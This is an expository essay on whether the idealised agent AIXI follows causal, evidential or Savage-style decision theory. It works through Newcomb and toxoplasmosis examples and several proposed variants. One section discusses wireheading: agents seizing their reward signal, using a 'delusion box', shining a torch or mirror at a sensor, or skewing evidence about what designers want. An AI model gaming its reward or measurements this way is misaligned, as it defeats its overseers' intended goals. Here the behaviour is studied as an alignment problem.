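A defender of the match can say that AIXI is still following CDT here but has a false belief about its influence. Under Lewis's formula, anyone who gave that much probability to controlling the twin's choice should also stay silent. But nothing in the copying program marks it as a belief about influence. Gallow points out that many people can hear two readings of the same counterfactual. On one reading of "if I had stayed silent, my twin would have stayed silent too", we reason back from the choice to whatever would have led to it, and the sentence is true. On the causal reading, which CDT requires, we hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence, and the sentence is false. The copying program gives the right percepts on either reading of its counterfactuals, and AIXI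 has no rule for preferring one.

Experience removes some of these confusions. If a light always came on when the agent pressed a button, but only because both happened at noon, the agent can press the button at another time. The percept will then eliminate every program in which that press would have turned on the light. With a perfect twin, no experiment helps, because the twin's choice matches the agent's whatever the agent does. AIXI therefore can't distinguish influence from a correlation that holds in every experiment it can perform. A program can even make the contents of an already sealed box depend on the action, which matters for Newcomb's problem.

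### Does AIXI supply the missing function?

Dai objected that causal decision theorists do not agree on a causal probability function. Armendt counts four versions of CDT and finds them very much alike in spirit, but says that their differences are philosophically significant. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions many proposals and presents two, which it says may not be equivalent. Lewis, however, thought that causal decision theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, similarly follows Joyce and the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that the prominent versions agree once the causal situation is described correctly.

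Anyone who accepts that condition accepts most of what Dai needs. An agent that acts on CDT needs a description of the causal situation, and the philosophers deliberately left open where it comes from. Gallow says that Lewis and Joyce wanted people with different accounts of causation to be able to share one decision theory. Joyce showed how to construct his function from similar worlds or from dependency hypotheses, and let readers specify the hypotheses through probabilities, objective chances or counterfactuals. This is a sensible way to keep a school of thought together, but it gives a programmer no rule for assigning the probabilities.

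AIXI's weighted sum over programs is such a rule. Once the universal Turing machine is chosen, the sum gives a definite, though uncomputable, probability for every percept after every history and action. If Dai's complaint was that nobody had specified a function at all, AIXI resolves it.

AIXI's rule contains no account of causation. It scores programs by their length and their fit to past percepts, so AIXI's causal beliefs are whatever the short programs that fit those percepts imply. Hutter's convergence result helps only a little, because it covers the actions the agent takes, whereas a causal probability function must also cover the actions it does not take. If AIXI never presses button B, programs that disagree about what B would do can all fit its percepts indefinitely, and only their lengths determine their relative weights.

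AIXI's defenders can reasonably reply that people also form their causal beliefs by fitting fairly simple hypotheses to experience, and that CDT tells agents how to choose given their beliefs, not how to form them. CDT's own formulas do not contain a theory of causation, so it would be unfair to demand one from AIXI. But this reply means that AIXI's contribution is a probability function taken from Solomonoff's theory of induction. A causal decision theorist who wanted to use that function would need some reason to think that short programs correctly represent what an agent's actions cause.

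### Evidential theory in the same form

Dai's other remark was that EDT also counts as an instance of CDT if the causal probability function is set equal to the ordinary one. The literature supports him. Joyce proved a representation theorem, a result that derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it yields either CDT or EDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with a formula from the statistician Leonard Savage:

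$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

Savage's formula uses a probability distribution P_a over percepts for each action a. The agent follows CDT if P_a(e) is P(e|do(a)) and EDT if it is P(e|a). Any agent that maximises expected utility fits the formula, so we learn almost nothing about AIXI from the fact that it fits.

Lewis's formula is more demanding, but only because he requires each K to specify what the agent's acts do and do not influence. Without this restriction, the formula is not causal. If we use a single K that is true in every possible world, then P(K) is 1 and the formula reduces to the expected value of the outcome given that the agent does A, which is EDT. If we instead group the worlds so that each K contains only worlds of equal value, every act receives the same expected utility, as Lewis noted.

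AIXI has the fixed weights that Lewis's formula requires, so it matches the formula in more than maximising expected utility. Fixed weights can change what an agent does. In the toxoplasmosis problem, an agent with separate hypotheses for being infected and not being infected pets the cat, but if it merges them into one hypothesis, it follows EDT and doesn't. Merging all of AIXI's programs into a single hypothesis, however, changes nothing, because the weighted sum over programs is already each policy's value under the whole mixture. Fixed weights alone therefore don't make AIXI causal rather than evidential.

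## Does it matter that AIXI's rewards are observed and not generated internally?

Under CDT, an agent can care about outcomes it will never observe. Someone who wants her children to live comfortably after her death has a reason under CDT to write a will. AIXI cannot have such a preference, because it adds up the rewards in its percepts, and an event that never affects those rewards has no value to it. Freeman's proposed change, in which the agent generates its rewards internally, would address this difference.

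Hutter put the reward in the percept because, except in special cases, designers know neither the environment nor the right utility function in advance. With an observed reward, a person can score the agent's behaviour as it acts, without defining what counts as good. If the agent generated its own utility, someone would have to write the utility function first.

### Utilities on histories and on hidden states

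The simplest version of the tweak, proposed in the forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* by Anja, replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u(h) on complete histories. The original AIXI is the special case in which u(h) is the sum of the rewards in h.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rigorously define agents that maximise a utility function over histories, partly because the original AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward. They show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more cycle is always better than pressing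 the button now, but an agent that always waits gets 0.

A utility function on histories still cannot depend directly on what the agent does not observe. For example, two environment programs might give identical percepts whatever the agent does, but differ in whether a lamp in a sealed room is on. The same actions produce the same history in both programs, so u(h) is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

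Alex Mennen's 2012 post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* removes this limit. An environment program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens, so Mennen makes the utility a function of both, u(q, a₁…a_m). In AIXI's equation, the rewards stand outside the sum over programs, where there is no q to refer to. Mennen therefore moves them inside the sum, which changes nothing, because every program in the sum produces the same percepts and so the same rewards. He then replaces them with the new utility:

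$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The utility function can now run q on the actions, inspect the lamp and score the result.

The two versions are closer than they look. At the end of a complete history h, the agent can average Mennen's utility over the programs that still fit:

$$u^{*}(h)=\sum_{q}w_q(h)\,u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$$

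This average depends only on the history, and an agent that maximises it makes the same choices as Mennen's. This helps explain how Wyeth and Hutter can say that their utilities on histories cover Mennen's proposal. But u* incorporates AIXI's whole system of beliefs, so nobody could write it down without first assigning utilities to the hidden states.

### A lamp and its sensor

Suppose an agent in its last cycle is looking after a broken lamp. A sensor sends a reward of 1 if it detects light and 0 otherwise. The agent can try to mend the lamp or shine a torch at the sensor. Mending works in programs with a total posterior weight of 0.8 and fails in the rest. Shining the torch always produces a reward of 1 but leaves the lamp broken.

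| What the agent maximises | Mend the lamp | Use the torch |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.8 | 1 |
| Utility of 1 if its history shows that the sensor registered light | 0.8 | 1 |
| Utility of 1 if the lamp works, according to the program | 0.8 | 0 |

The first two agents use the torch and the third mends the lamp. The second agent behaves exactly like the first, even though it generates its utility internally. An agent's choice here depends on whether its utility is about the sensor or the lamp, not on where the agent calculates it.

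A designer could make the second agent's utility penalise using the torch, since the agent's history includes its actions. Mennen points out that the agent would then exploit any flaw in the penalty. It might, for example, use a mirror to reflect daylight onto the sensor.

### Does the tweak prevent wireheading?

An agent that seizes control of its own reward signal is wireheading. Freeman thought that generating rewards internally would fix one of the problems with AIXI listed by another commenter, Tim Tyler. Tyler replied that this "makes no difference whatsoever to the wirehead problem".

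*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own percepts. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r < 1 if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p, because a working box provides the maximum reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.8, the agent should use the box once p exceeds 5/6, and it can raise p by exploring.

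Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments are not complete proofs. He also reports that Ring and Orseau apply a similar argument to a goal-seeking agent, which receives no reward and checks its observations to see whether it has reached its goal. This agent generates its utility internally and still chooses the box, which supports Tyler.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the states of that model. In his main example, the environment has three switches, s, r and v. In each cycle, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The switch s follows a fixed rule that depends on r and v, except 1% of the time. The agent can see s and v but not r, and its utility is 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also set its own readings of s and v to any values.

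Setting its own readings would not help this agent, because its utility depends on the real position of r as represented in its model. Doing so would also make it lose track of s and v, and its guesses would get worse as the rule-breaking cycles accumulated. The agent therefore leaves its readings alone. If the switches never broke the rule, however, an agent that had learned the model would gain nothing from continuing to watch them. Hibbard admits that he offers examples and not a general proof.

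Tyler's claim is therefore too strong, but so is Mennen's claim that his variant carries "no danger" of wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines Hibbard's argument and concludes that some utility functions on states favor self-delusion. In the lamp example, the sensor is also part of the environment, so a utility function can be about hidden states and still assign maximum utility when the sensor registers light.

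A utility function also has to identify the things it refers to in the agent's model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to match "John Smith" and "health" to something it has learned. He thinks designers know enough about the physical world to make this work, but that it would be impossible if they knew nothing about the environment. Mennen's version is harder, because his utility function has to recognise a lamp in any program. Hibbard replies that using observed rewards also requires a strong assumption, which is that the rewards accurately indicate what the agent should be doing.

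Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right. It scores each history by averaging candidate functions, weighted by their probability given that history. The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* argues that this rules out wireheading in the traditional sense, because the agent updates its utility function by an abstract process and not through a physical signal it could seize. But the agent might still tamper with the evidence. If it could make its history suggest that its designers prefer darkness, it could leave a broken lamp unrepaired and score well. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* treats this shifting of evidence towards easier goals as a separate problem from direct wireheading.

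### Must rewards be single numbers that add up?

Tyler also objected that AIXI's reward is a single number, whereas an animal has millions of pain sensors working in parallel. Freeman answered that a single number can hold many smaller ones. For example, a 1,024-bit number can hold sixteen 64-bit numbers. Tyler replied that this does not work if the agent maximises the sum of its rewards.

Tyler was right about this. Suppose a designer packs two scores from 0 to 99 into one reward by writing them side by side. Scores of 3 and 90 become 0390, and scores of 4 and 0 become 0400. AIXI prefers the second reward, although that means losing 90 points on one score to gain one point on the other. Freeman conceded that he had been thinking of a different design. He said that for AIXI, some code in the environment would have to combine everything into one utility and send that as the reward.

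His concession shows that adding up rewards is less restrictive than it sounds. The environment can send zero reward until the last cycle, then a single reward that scores the whole history. The total can then be any function of the history, even one that scoring each cycle separately could not produce, such as whether a light came on exactly once. The tweak moves the scoring code from the environment into the agent.

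Receiving reward as a single number doesn't set AIXI apart from CDT either, since CDT also gives each outcome one utility, however many considerations go into it. Tyler also said that pain sensors save an animal from having to discover by experiment what hurts. Such sensors help an agent learn, but a CDT agent without them would lack that advantage too.

### What is stopping worth?

Nobody explicitly chose the value that AIXI's equation gives to the probability that goes missing when programs stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and proves that an agent like AIXI acts as if it would enter a permanent state with zero reward when its percepts stop.

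Death has a value of zero, which is the worst possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1 but the best if they run from −1 to 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are all negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change the agent's choice, because the value of death stays at zero while the other values fall. This differs from ordinary expected utility theory, where subtracting the same amount from the utility of every outcome never changes a choice.

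An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows the effect. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies rewards by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of having survived also halves each cycle. The table shows these values under other assumptions.

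| Rewards for the safe and risky actions | Value of each cycle after stopping | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

In the second row, subtracting 3 from both rewards makes the risky policy better. In the third row, the value of stopping also falls by 3, and the safe policy is better again.

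The last row is based on a different interpretation of the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and they study a cautious agent that assumes the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is zero, that continuation is a reward of zero forever, which gives the usual AIXI values. In the example, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent assigns a value of 1 to each cycle after stopping and takes the risk.

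A CDT agent's utilities could express any of these attitudes. Its designer would treat stopping as an outcome and give it a utility of zero or any other number. Wyeth and Hutter show that assuming the worst is equivalent to maximizing ordinary expected utility with a suitable value for each history that stops early, so it is compatible with CDT's averaging over probabilities. In their general version of AIXI, the designer can set those values directly.

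The value of stopping also matters less as AIXI gains experience. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero along the course of action it takes. This happens even if the danger is real, because AIXI only observes its own survival. It may still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

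### Different values, same decision theory

In the match with Lewis's formula, the tweak only replaces the total reward that a policy would earn under each program with some other measure of what would happen under that program. The weights w_q(h), which are what CDT and EDT disagree about, stay fixed across policies.

In the lamp example, suppose that choosing to mend the lamp were evidence that it was beyond repair and so lowered the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.3. An evidential agent would value mending at 0.3 under all three utilities, while a causal agent would still value it at 0.8. Wireheading does not depend on the decision theory. As Hibbard notes, Ring and Orseau's argument holds however the agent calculates its probabilities, so an evidential agent that wanted only high rewards would also use the delusion box.

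The tweak brings AIXI a little closer to Lewis's wording, in which dependency hypotheses cover whatever the agent cares about. The two programs for the sealed room count as one hypothesis for the original AIXI, but as two for an agent that cares about the lamp. But no experience can change the two programs' relative weights, so the agent's opinion about the lamp depends entirely on their lengths.

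Freeman's tweak changes what AIXI values but not its decision theory. AIXI does not need the tweak to count as causal, because CDT does not restrict what an agent may want. An agent that wants only high numbers in its percepts can follow CDT just as well as one that wants the lamp to work.

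## Could AIXI just as well be called evidential, or neither?

AIXI keeps its weights fixed while it compares actions, as CDT requires. But an EDT agent would do the same if it believed that its actions revealed nothing about its environment. In another forum discussion, a commenter assumed that AIXI uses ordinary Bayesian decision theory and that this is EDT. This view is defensible because CDT and EDT agree for any agent whose actions depend only on what it has observed.

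### When conditioning and intervening agree

A dualistic agent computes its action from the history, on a work tape that the environment cannot access. Let s stand for any fact about the environment that the agent has not observed. If the action depends on nothing but the history h, then P(a|h,s) equals P(a|h), and two lines of algebra give the result:

$$P(s\mid h,a)=\frac{P(s\mid h)\,P(a\mid h,s)}{P(a\mid h)}=P(s\mid h)$$

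$$P(e\mid h,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid h,a)\,P(e\mid h,s,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(e\mid h,s,a)=P(e\mid h,do(a))$$

The first line uses Bayes' rule to show that the action provides no evidence about s. The second line starts with the probability that EDT uses and ends with the one that CDT uses. The argument also applies to an agent that chooses by tossing a coin, provided the coin has no connection with s.

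In the toxoplasmosis problem, an infected agent of this kind would pet the cat as often as an uninfected one, so the figures of 80% and 20% would not apply. With a 50% chance of infection, EDT would value petting at −4 and walking past at −5, as CDT does.

The algebra divides by P(a|h), so every available action must have nonzero probability. An agent that knew its own deterministic policy would assign zero probability to every action except the one it will take, and EDT could not evaluate the rest. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, avoids this problem by considering only agents that are uncertain what they will decide.

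AIXI's definition contains no action probabilities, so applying EDT to it requires adding some. Wyeth and Hutter describe one way to do this, using a mixture of all pairs of a policy and an environment, with each pair weighted by the policy's weight times the environment's weight. The probability of the past actions and the latest one is then a separate factor that cancels from the numerator and denominator of P(e|h,a), leaving AIXI's usual mixture up to a constant factor. An agent could therefore be unsure of its own policy, condition on its actions as EDT prescribes, and still make essentially AIXI's predictions, as long as it thought its policy and environment were independent. Without that independence the factor does not cancel, which is why Wyeth and Hutter classify their variant, joint AIXI, as evidential.

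Hoang's paper also supports the evidential reading. It scores each decision by the ordinary conditional expectation of the reward, then proves that no agent can guarantee that it will choose the highest-scoring one. Suppose an agent faces two opaque boxes and is 70% sure that it will take the left one. A predictor who knows this puts the prize in the right one. The agent, which knows how the predictor works, now thinks it 70% likely that it will choose wrongly. The theorem does not apply to AIXI because, in Hutter's setting, the reward can depend on the action but not on AIXI's uncertainty about the action, so ordinary conditional expectations are enough to find the best choice.

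Philosophers have also looked for agreement between EDT and CDT in less artificial agents. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that agents who follow EDT can often break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspecting on their beliefs and desires. AIXI is an extreme case because the history and the formula determine its action (apart from ties), so an observer who knew both could learn nothing more by watching it act.

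### Savage's theory

If CDT and EDT agree about AIXI, it may be more accurate to use a theory that does not distinguish them. Savage developed one before the dispute arose. As Huttegger summarises it, states of the world are outside the agent's control and have probabilities, while acts turn states into consequences and have no probabilities. Writing a(s) for the consequence of act a in state s, the expected utility is

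$$U(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a(s))$$

For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella uses the same probability of rain for both options. In Everitt and colleagues' version of the formula, P_a(e) is the total probability of the states in which a leads to e.

AIXI fits Savage's framework in the same way it fits Lewis's formula, with environment programs as the states and their posterior weights as the probabilities. Neither AIXI nor Savage's framework assigns probabilities to the agent's actions.

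CDT and EDT depart from Savage's framework because they also cover cases in which the agent's act is correlated with the state. Those cases require a choice between P(s) and P(s|a). This choice doesn't arise in Savage's theory, which takes P_a as given. Everitt and colleagues treat Savage's theory as the decision theory for dualistic agents, for which they think the right P_a is usually clear.

### A hidden state behind the action

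It is unclear which label, if any, fits an embedded agent. In Everitt and colleagues' causal graph, the hidden state s contains information about such an agent that the agent itself lacks. CDT weights each hidden state by P(s), while EDT weights it by P(s|a).

In their model of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full or empty, each with a prior probability of 0.5. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, the agent takes one box with probability 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both.

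| | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000 |

The model has an arrow from the contents of the box to the action to represent the link that the prediction creates between them, although in the story the contents do not influence the agent. CDT ignores this link when it intervenes on the action, while EDT uses the link.

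If the agent's action depended only on what it had seen, it would be equally likely to take one box whether the opaque box was full or empty. EDT would then also give $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. But in this model the predictor would be right only half the time. Dualism makes the two theories agree here by removing the predictive skill that made the problem interesting.

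### Three theories for repeated choices

Philosophers usually discuss a single choice, but AIXI makes a sequence of them. Everitt and colleagues therefore extend CDT and EDT to agents that act for a fixed number of cycles. Their model, μ, starts with a hidden state and then alternates actions and percepts. Each action or percept can depend on the hidden state and on all earlier actions and percepts. The model must leave some uncertainty about every action, because an evidential agent could not otherwise condition on it.

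They find two natural extensions of EDT and one of CDT. In sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT), the agent treats its next action as evidence about the hidden state. In sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT), it treats its whole remaining policy π as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. In sequential causal decision theory (SCDT), it intervenes on its next action. The theories give the next percept these probabilities:

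$$\text{SAEDT: }\sum_s \mu(s\mid h,a)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$$

$$\text{SPEDT: }\sum_s \mu(s\mid h,\pi)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,\pi)$$

$$\text{SCDT: }\sum_s \mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,h,a)$$

CDT has only one extension because also intervening on later actions doesn't change the probability of the next percept. An intervention removes the model's probability for the action, so it provides no evidence about the hidden state, and later actions happen too late to affect the percept. The probabilities of the later percepts sum to 1, which leaves the SCDT formula.

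The two evidential theories give different answers in a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. Half of all agents have the parasite, which reduces their utility by 10. An agent can first visit a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. Among agents that don't visit the doctor, all the healthy ones meet a kitten, but infected ones do so with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten is worth 1, and as before, infected agents pet with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Infected and healthy agents are equally likely to visit the doctor.

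Both evidential theories advise against petting a kitten, so the agent chooses between visiting the doctor, which is worth −4, and staying away and not petting. Under SAEDT, staying away is no evidence about infection. The agent expects to meet no kitten with probability 0.4, which would mean that it was infected, so staying away is worth about −4.3 and it visits the doctor. Under SPEDT, the agent also treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one as evidence that it is healthy. This lowers the probability of meeting no kitten to 10/31, or about 0.32, and raises the value of staying away to about −3.5, so the agent does not visit the doctor. An SCDT agent would pet the kitten, but it values staying away at −4.4, so it visits the doctor, like the SAEDT agent.

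Everitt and colleagues also consider two variants of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract under which it owes $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An SCDT agent values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, against $501,000 for refusing and taking both. Agents that follow the evidential theories would not sign, because they already expect $990,000 from taking one box. In the second, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent that looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, so it prefers not to look. An SCDT agent takes both boxes anyway and does not care whether it looks.

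| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

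Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers end up with the most utility. By that standard, an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and pet the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem. CDT fails the first and EDT fails the second, so they conclude that neither is the final answer for embedded agents. A causal decision theorist would reject the standard, for the reasons Joyce's Rachel gave.

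### When there is only one hidden state

Everitt and colleagues prove that SCDT and SAEDT agree if there is only one possible hidden state. The agent is then certain of that state with or without conditioning on an action, so the weights μ(s|h) and μ(s|h,a) are both 1 and the two formulas are identical.

SPEDT can still differ from SAEDT and SCDT. Suppose a fair coin lands before the agent chooses whether to stand or sit, and the agent's model gives standing a probability of 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails. Only the coin's result is hidden at first, and the agent sees it before choosing. When SPEDT conditions on a policy of standing whatever happens, the probability of heads rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. SAEDT and SCDT leave it at 0.5.

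Any model can be rewritten with a single hidden state by treating uncertainty about the hidden state as chance in the environment. The probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same, so the two evidential theories choose as before, but SCDT now makes the same choices as SAEDT. Merging the two hypotheses about infection in the toxoplasmosis problem had the same effect. An SCDT agent's decision therefore depends on how the modeller divides the uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. Everitt and colleagues describe finding a general principle for this division as an open question.

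CDT and EDT agree about AIXI because the weights AIXI gives to programs do not depend on the action it is considering. This theorem does not explain the agreement, since AIXI considers infinitely many programs and which one is running is hidden from it.

### Can a dualistic theory describe these problems?

According to Everitt and colleagues, Savage's theory cannot properly formalise either Newcomb's problem or the toxoplasmosis problem, because it is unclear what P_a should be. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one could give the opaque box a 0.5 probability of being full under both actions, or a probability of 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Savage's theory allows either choice, and recommends taking both boxes with the first and one box with the second.

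Their verdict is right about the dispute, but a dualistic theory can still describe each side's answer. The theory cannot express the probability of the action given the hidden state, so it cannot represent a correlation between the action and a fact the action does not influence. The modeller has to settle the disagreement between CDT and EDT before writing down P_a.

AIXI's P_a comes from the universal mixture, not from a modeller. Wyeth and Hutter show how to turn a joint distribution over actions and percepts into an environment by keeping the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action, and discarding the probabilities of the actions. Applied to the Newcomb model above, this produces an environment in which taking one box yields the million with probability 0.99. If AIXI were certain that this was its environment, it would choose as SAEDT recommends. In another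 possible environment, the million is there with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. If AIXI were certain of that one, it would choose as SCDT recommends. Both environments are computable (with computable values for the probabilities), so both have some weight in the mixture.

AIXI would use the same decision rule in both cases. The difference lies in the environment, where a correlation between an action and a hidden fact can appear only as a percept that depends on the action. AIXI cannot represent the correlation separately from an effect.

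### Past actions as evidence

Unlike AIXI, all three sequential theories treat the agent's past actions as evidence about the hidden state. Even SCDT applies the do-operator only to the action the agent is about to take.

Suppose an SCDT agent thinks that it has the parasite with probability 0.5, and then pets a cat. The cat purrs, as it would have done for any agent. With petting rates of 0.8 for infected agents and 0.2 for healthy ones, the agent's new probability of infection is

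$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8$$

An agent reasoning as AIXI does would multiply the prior only by the probability of the purr given the petting and the hidden state. That probability is 1 in both states, so the probability of infection stays at 0.5. If the agent pets a second cat, and the same rates apply independently, the SCDT agent's probability of infection rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, while the AIXI-style agent's is still 0.5. AIXI can learn from the percepts that follow its actions, but not from its past actions alone.

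This can change what the agent does next. If a doctor offers, after the first petting, to remove the parasite for a fee of 6, the SCDT agent accepts because it expects to lose 8 otherwise, while the AIXI-style agent declines because it expects to lose only 5. Both agents treat the action they are now considering as an intervention, and no predictor is involved.

The same feature of SCDT also affects its plans. Suppose the illness appears one cycle after the decision about the cat, and nothing the agent does or sees in between affects or reveals it. SCDT intervenes on the petting when it predicts the first percept. When it predicts the illness in the second cycle, the petting is already part of the imagined history, so SCDT treats it as evidence. Petting is then worth 1 − 8 = −7 and walking past is worth −2, the same values as under EDT. The delay alone makes the SCDT agent walk past the cat.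 This does not happen in Everitt and colleagues' sequential examples, because the first action in each is equally likely in every hidden state.

One could repair SCDT by intervening on every action in a plan and counting actions as evidence only after the agent performs them. But the agent would then change its mind partway through the plan. With the doctor's fee at 6, it would plan to pet the cat and decline the doctor, because it would put the probability of infection at 0.5. After petting the cat, it would raise that probability to 0.8 and accept the doctor. Everitt and colleagues define their theories recursively so that agents carry out the plans they make.

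An AIXI-style agent with a fixed lifetime avoids both problems. It values petting at −4 and walking past at −5 no matter when the illness appears, and it does not revise its belief about the parasite just because a planned action is now in the past. In this respect AIXI is more consistently causal than SCDT, but it ignores any evidence its past actions could have provided.

### Past actions as interventions

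Some researchers have argued that an agent should ignore the evidence from its own actions. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, consider an agent that does not know which of several environments it faces but has a suitable policy for each. They call their method the Bayesian control rule. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, takes an action from the policy designed for that environment, and updates its beliefs only when it receives an observation. If m is one of the possible environments and P(m) its prior probability, the posterior probability is proportional to

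$$P(m)\prod_{\tau}P(o_\tau\mid m,h_\tau,a_\tau)$$

where h_τ is the history before cycle τ. The product contains the probabilities of the observations but not those of the actions. AIXI's posterior weights have the same form, with 2^(−ℓ(q)) as the prior and factors of 1 or 0 according to whether the program gives the right percept. The rules for choosing actions are different, since AIXI maximises expected reward and Ortega and Braun's agent samples.

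*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) illustrates the idea with a statistician modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number and uses her model to guess the second. She would not treat her guess as new data, because it reflects only what she already believed. But if the source of the numbers receives her guess and responds with a third number, that response is informative, and she has to take her guess into account to interpret it. AIXI likewise treats its actions as inputs that help it interpret the percepts that follow.

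In their 2009 paper, Ortega and Braun tested the Bayesian control rule in a small simulation with two possible environments. The policy for environment 1 produces the action 1 with probability 0.9, and the environment produces the observation 1 with probability 0.6. For environment 0, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. When the true environment was 0, an agent using the rule always came to behave correctly. An agent that also updated on its own actions sometimes did so and sometimes became convinced that it was in environment 1.

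The failure occurs because an agent that treats its actions as evidence gives them more weight than its observations. Observing a 1 multiplies the odds in favour of environment 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but producing a 1 multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Once the agent begins to favour environment 1, it produces more 1s, takes them as strong confirmation and then produces still more.

The agent's failure depended on its false model of itself, so the failure alone is not a reason to prefer causal reasoning to evidential reasoning. The agent assumed that its actions came from the policy suited to the true environment, but they came from whichever policy it had sampled, and the sampling depended only on its history. If it had used the right probabilities for its actions, they would have been the same for both environments and would have cancelled, as in the two lines of algebra above. An evidential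 agent with a correct model of itself would therefore have learned as well as the causal one.

Past actions are therefore evidence only if something hidden influences them other than through the observed history. The parasite influences cat petting in this way, so someone who has petted a cat should be more worried about being infected, and SCDT gets this right. Nothing like that influences the statistician's guess or the actions of a dualistic agent. AIXI's way of learning is correct for the kind of agent Hutter defined, but it would lose information if something in the environment could interfere with the agent's choices.

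| | The action under consideration | Past actions |
|---|---|---|
| SAEDT | Evidence | Evidence |
| SCDT | Intervention | Evidence |
| Bayesian control rule | Intervention | Intervention |
| AIXI | Input to the programs | Input to the programs |

### Causal, evidential or Savage's

Evidential is the weakest of the three labels. Applying it to AIXI requires adding action probabilities, which AIXI's definition lacks, and making them independent of the environment so that conditioning on an action doesn't change beliefs about the environment. SAEDT, the closest evidential theory for repeated choices, also differs from AIXI in that it learns from past actions.

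The causal label has more support. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal". *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes a CDT agent that simulates what would happen if its output signal were replaced by each possible action, and AIXI does much the same when it runs each program on each action. According to the essay *coherent care*, EDT needs only probabilities and utilities, whereas CDT also needs some counterfactual structure. AIXI has such a structure in the probabilities ν(e||a).

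However, a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem can know that its choice is correlated with the box's contents and ignore the correlation because the choice does not affect them, whereas AIXI has no such correlation to ignore. As another forum commenter put it, causality will naturally look fundamental to an agent that thinks it intervenes from outside the system. AIXI is causal because of how Hutter separated it from its environment, and it cannot consider the evidential alternative.

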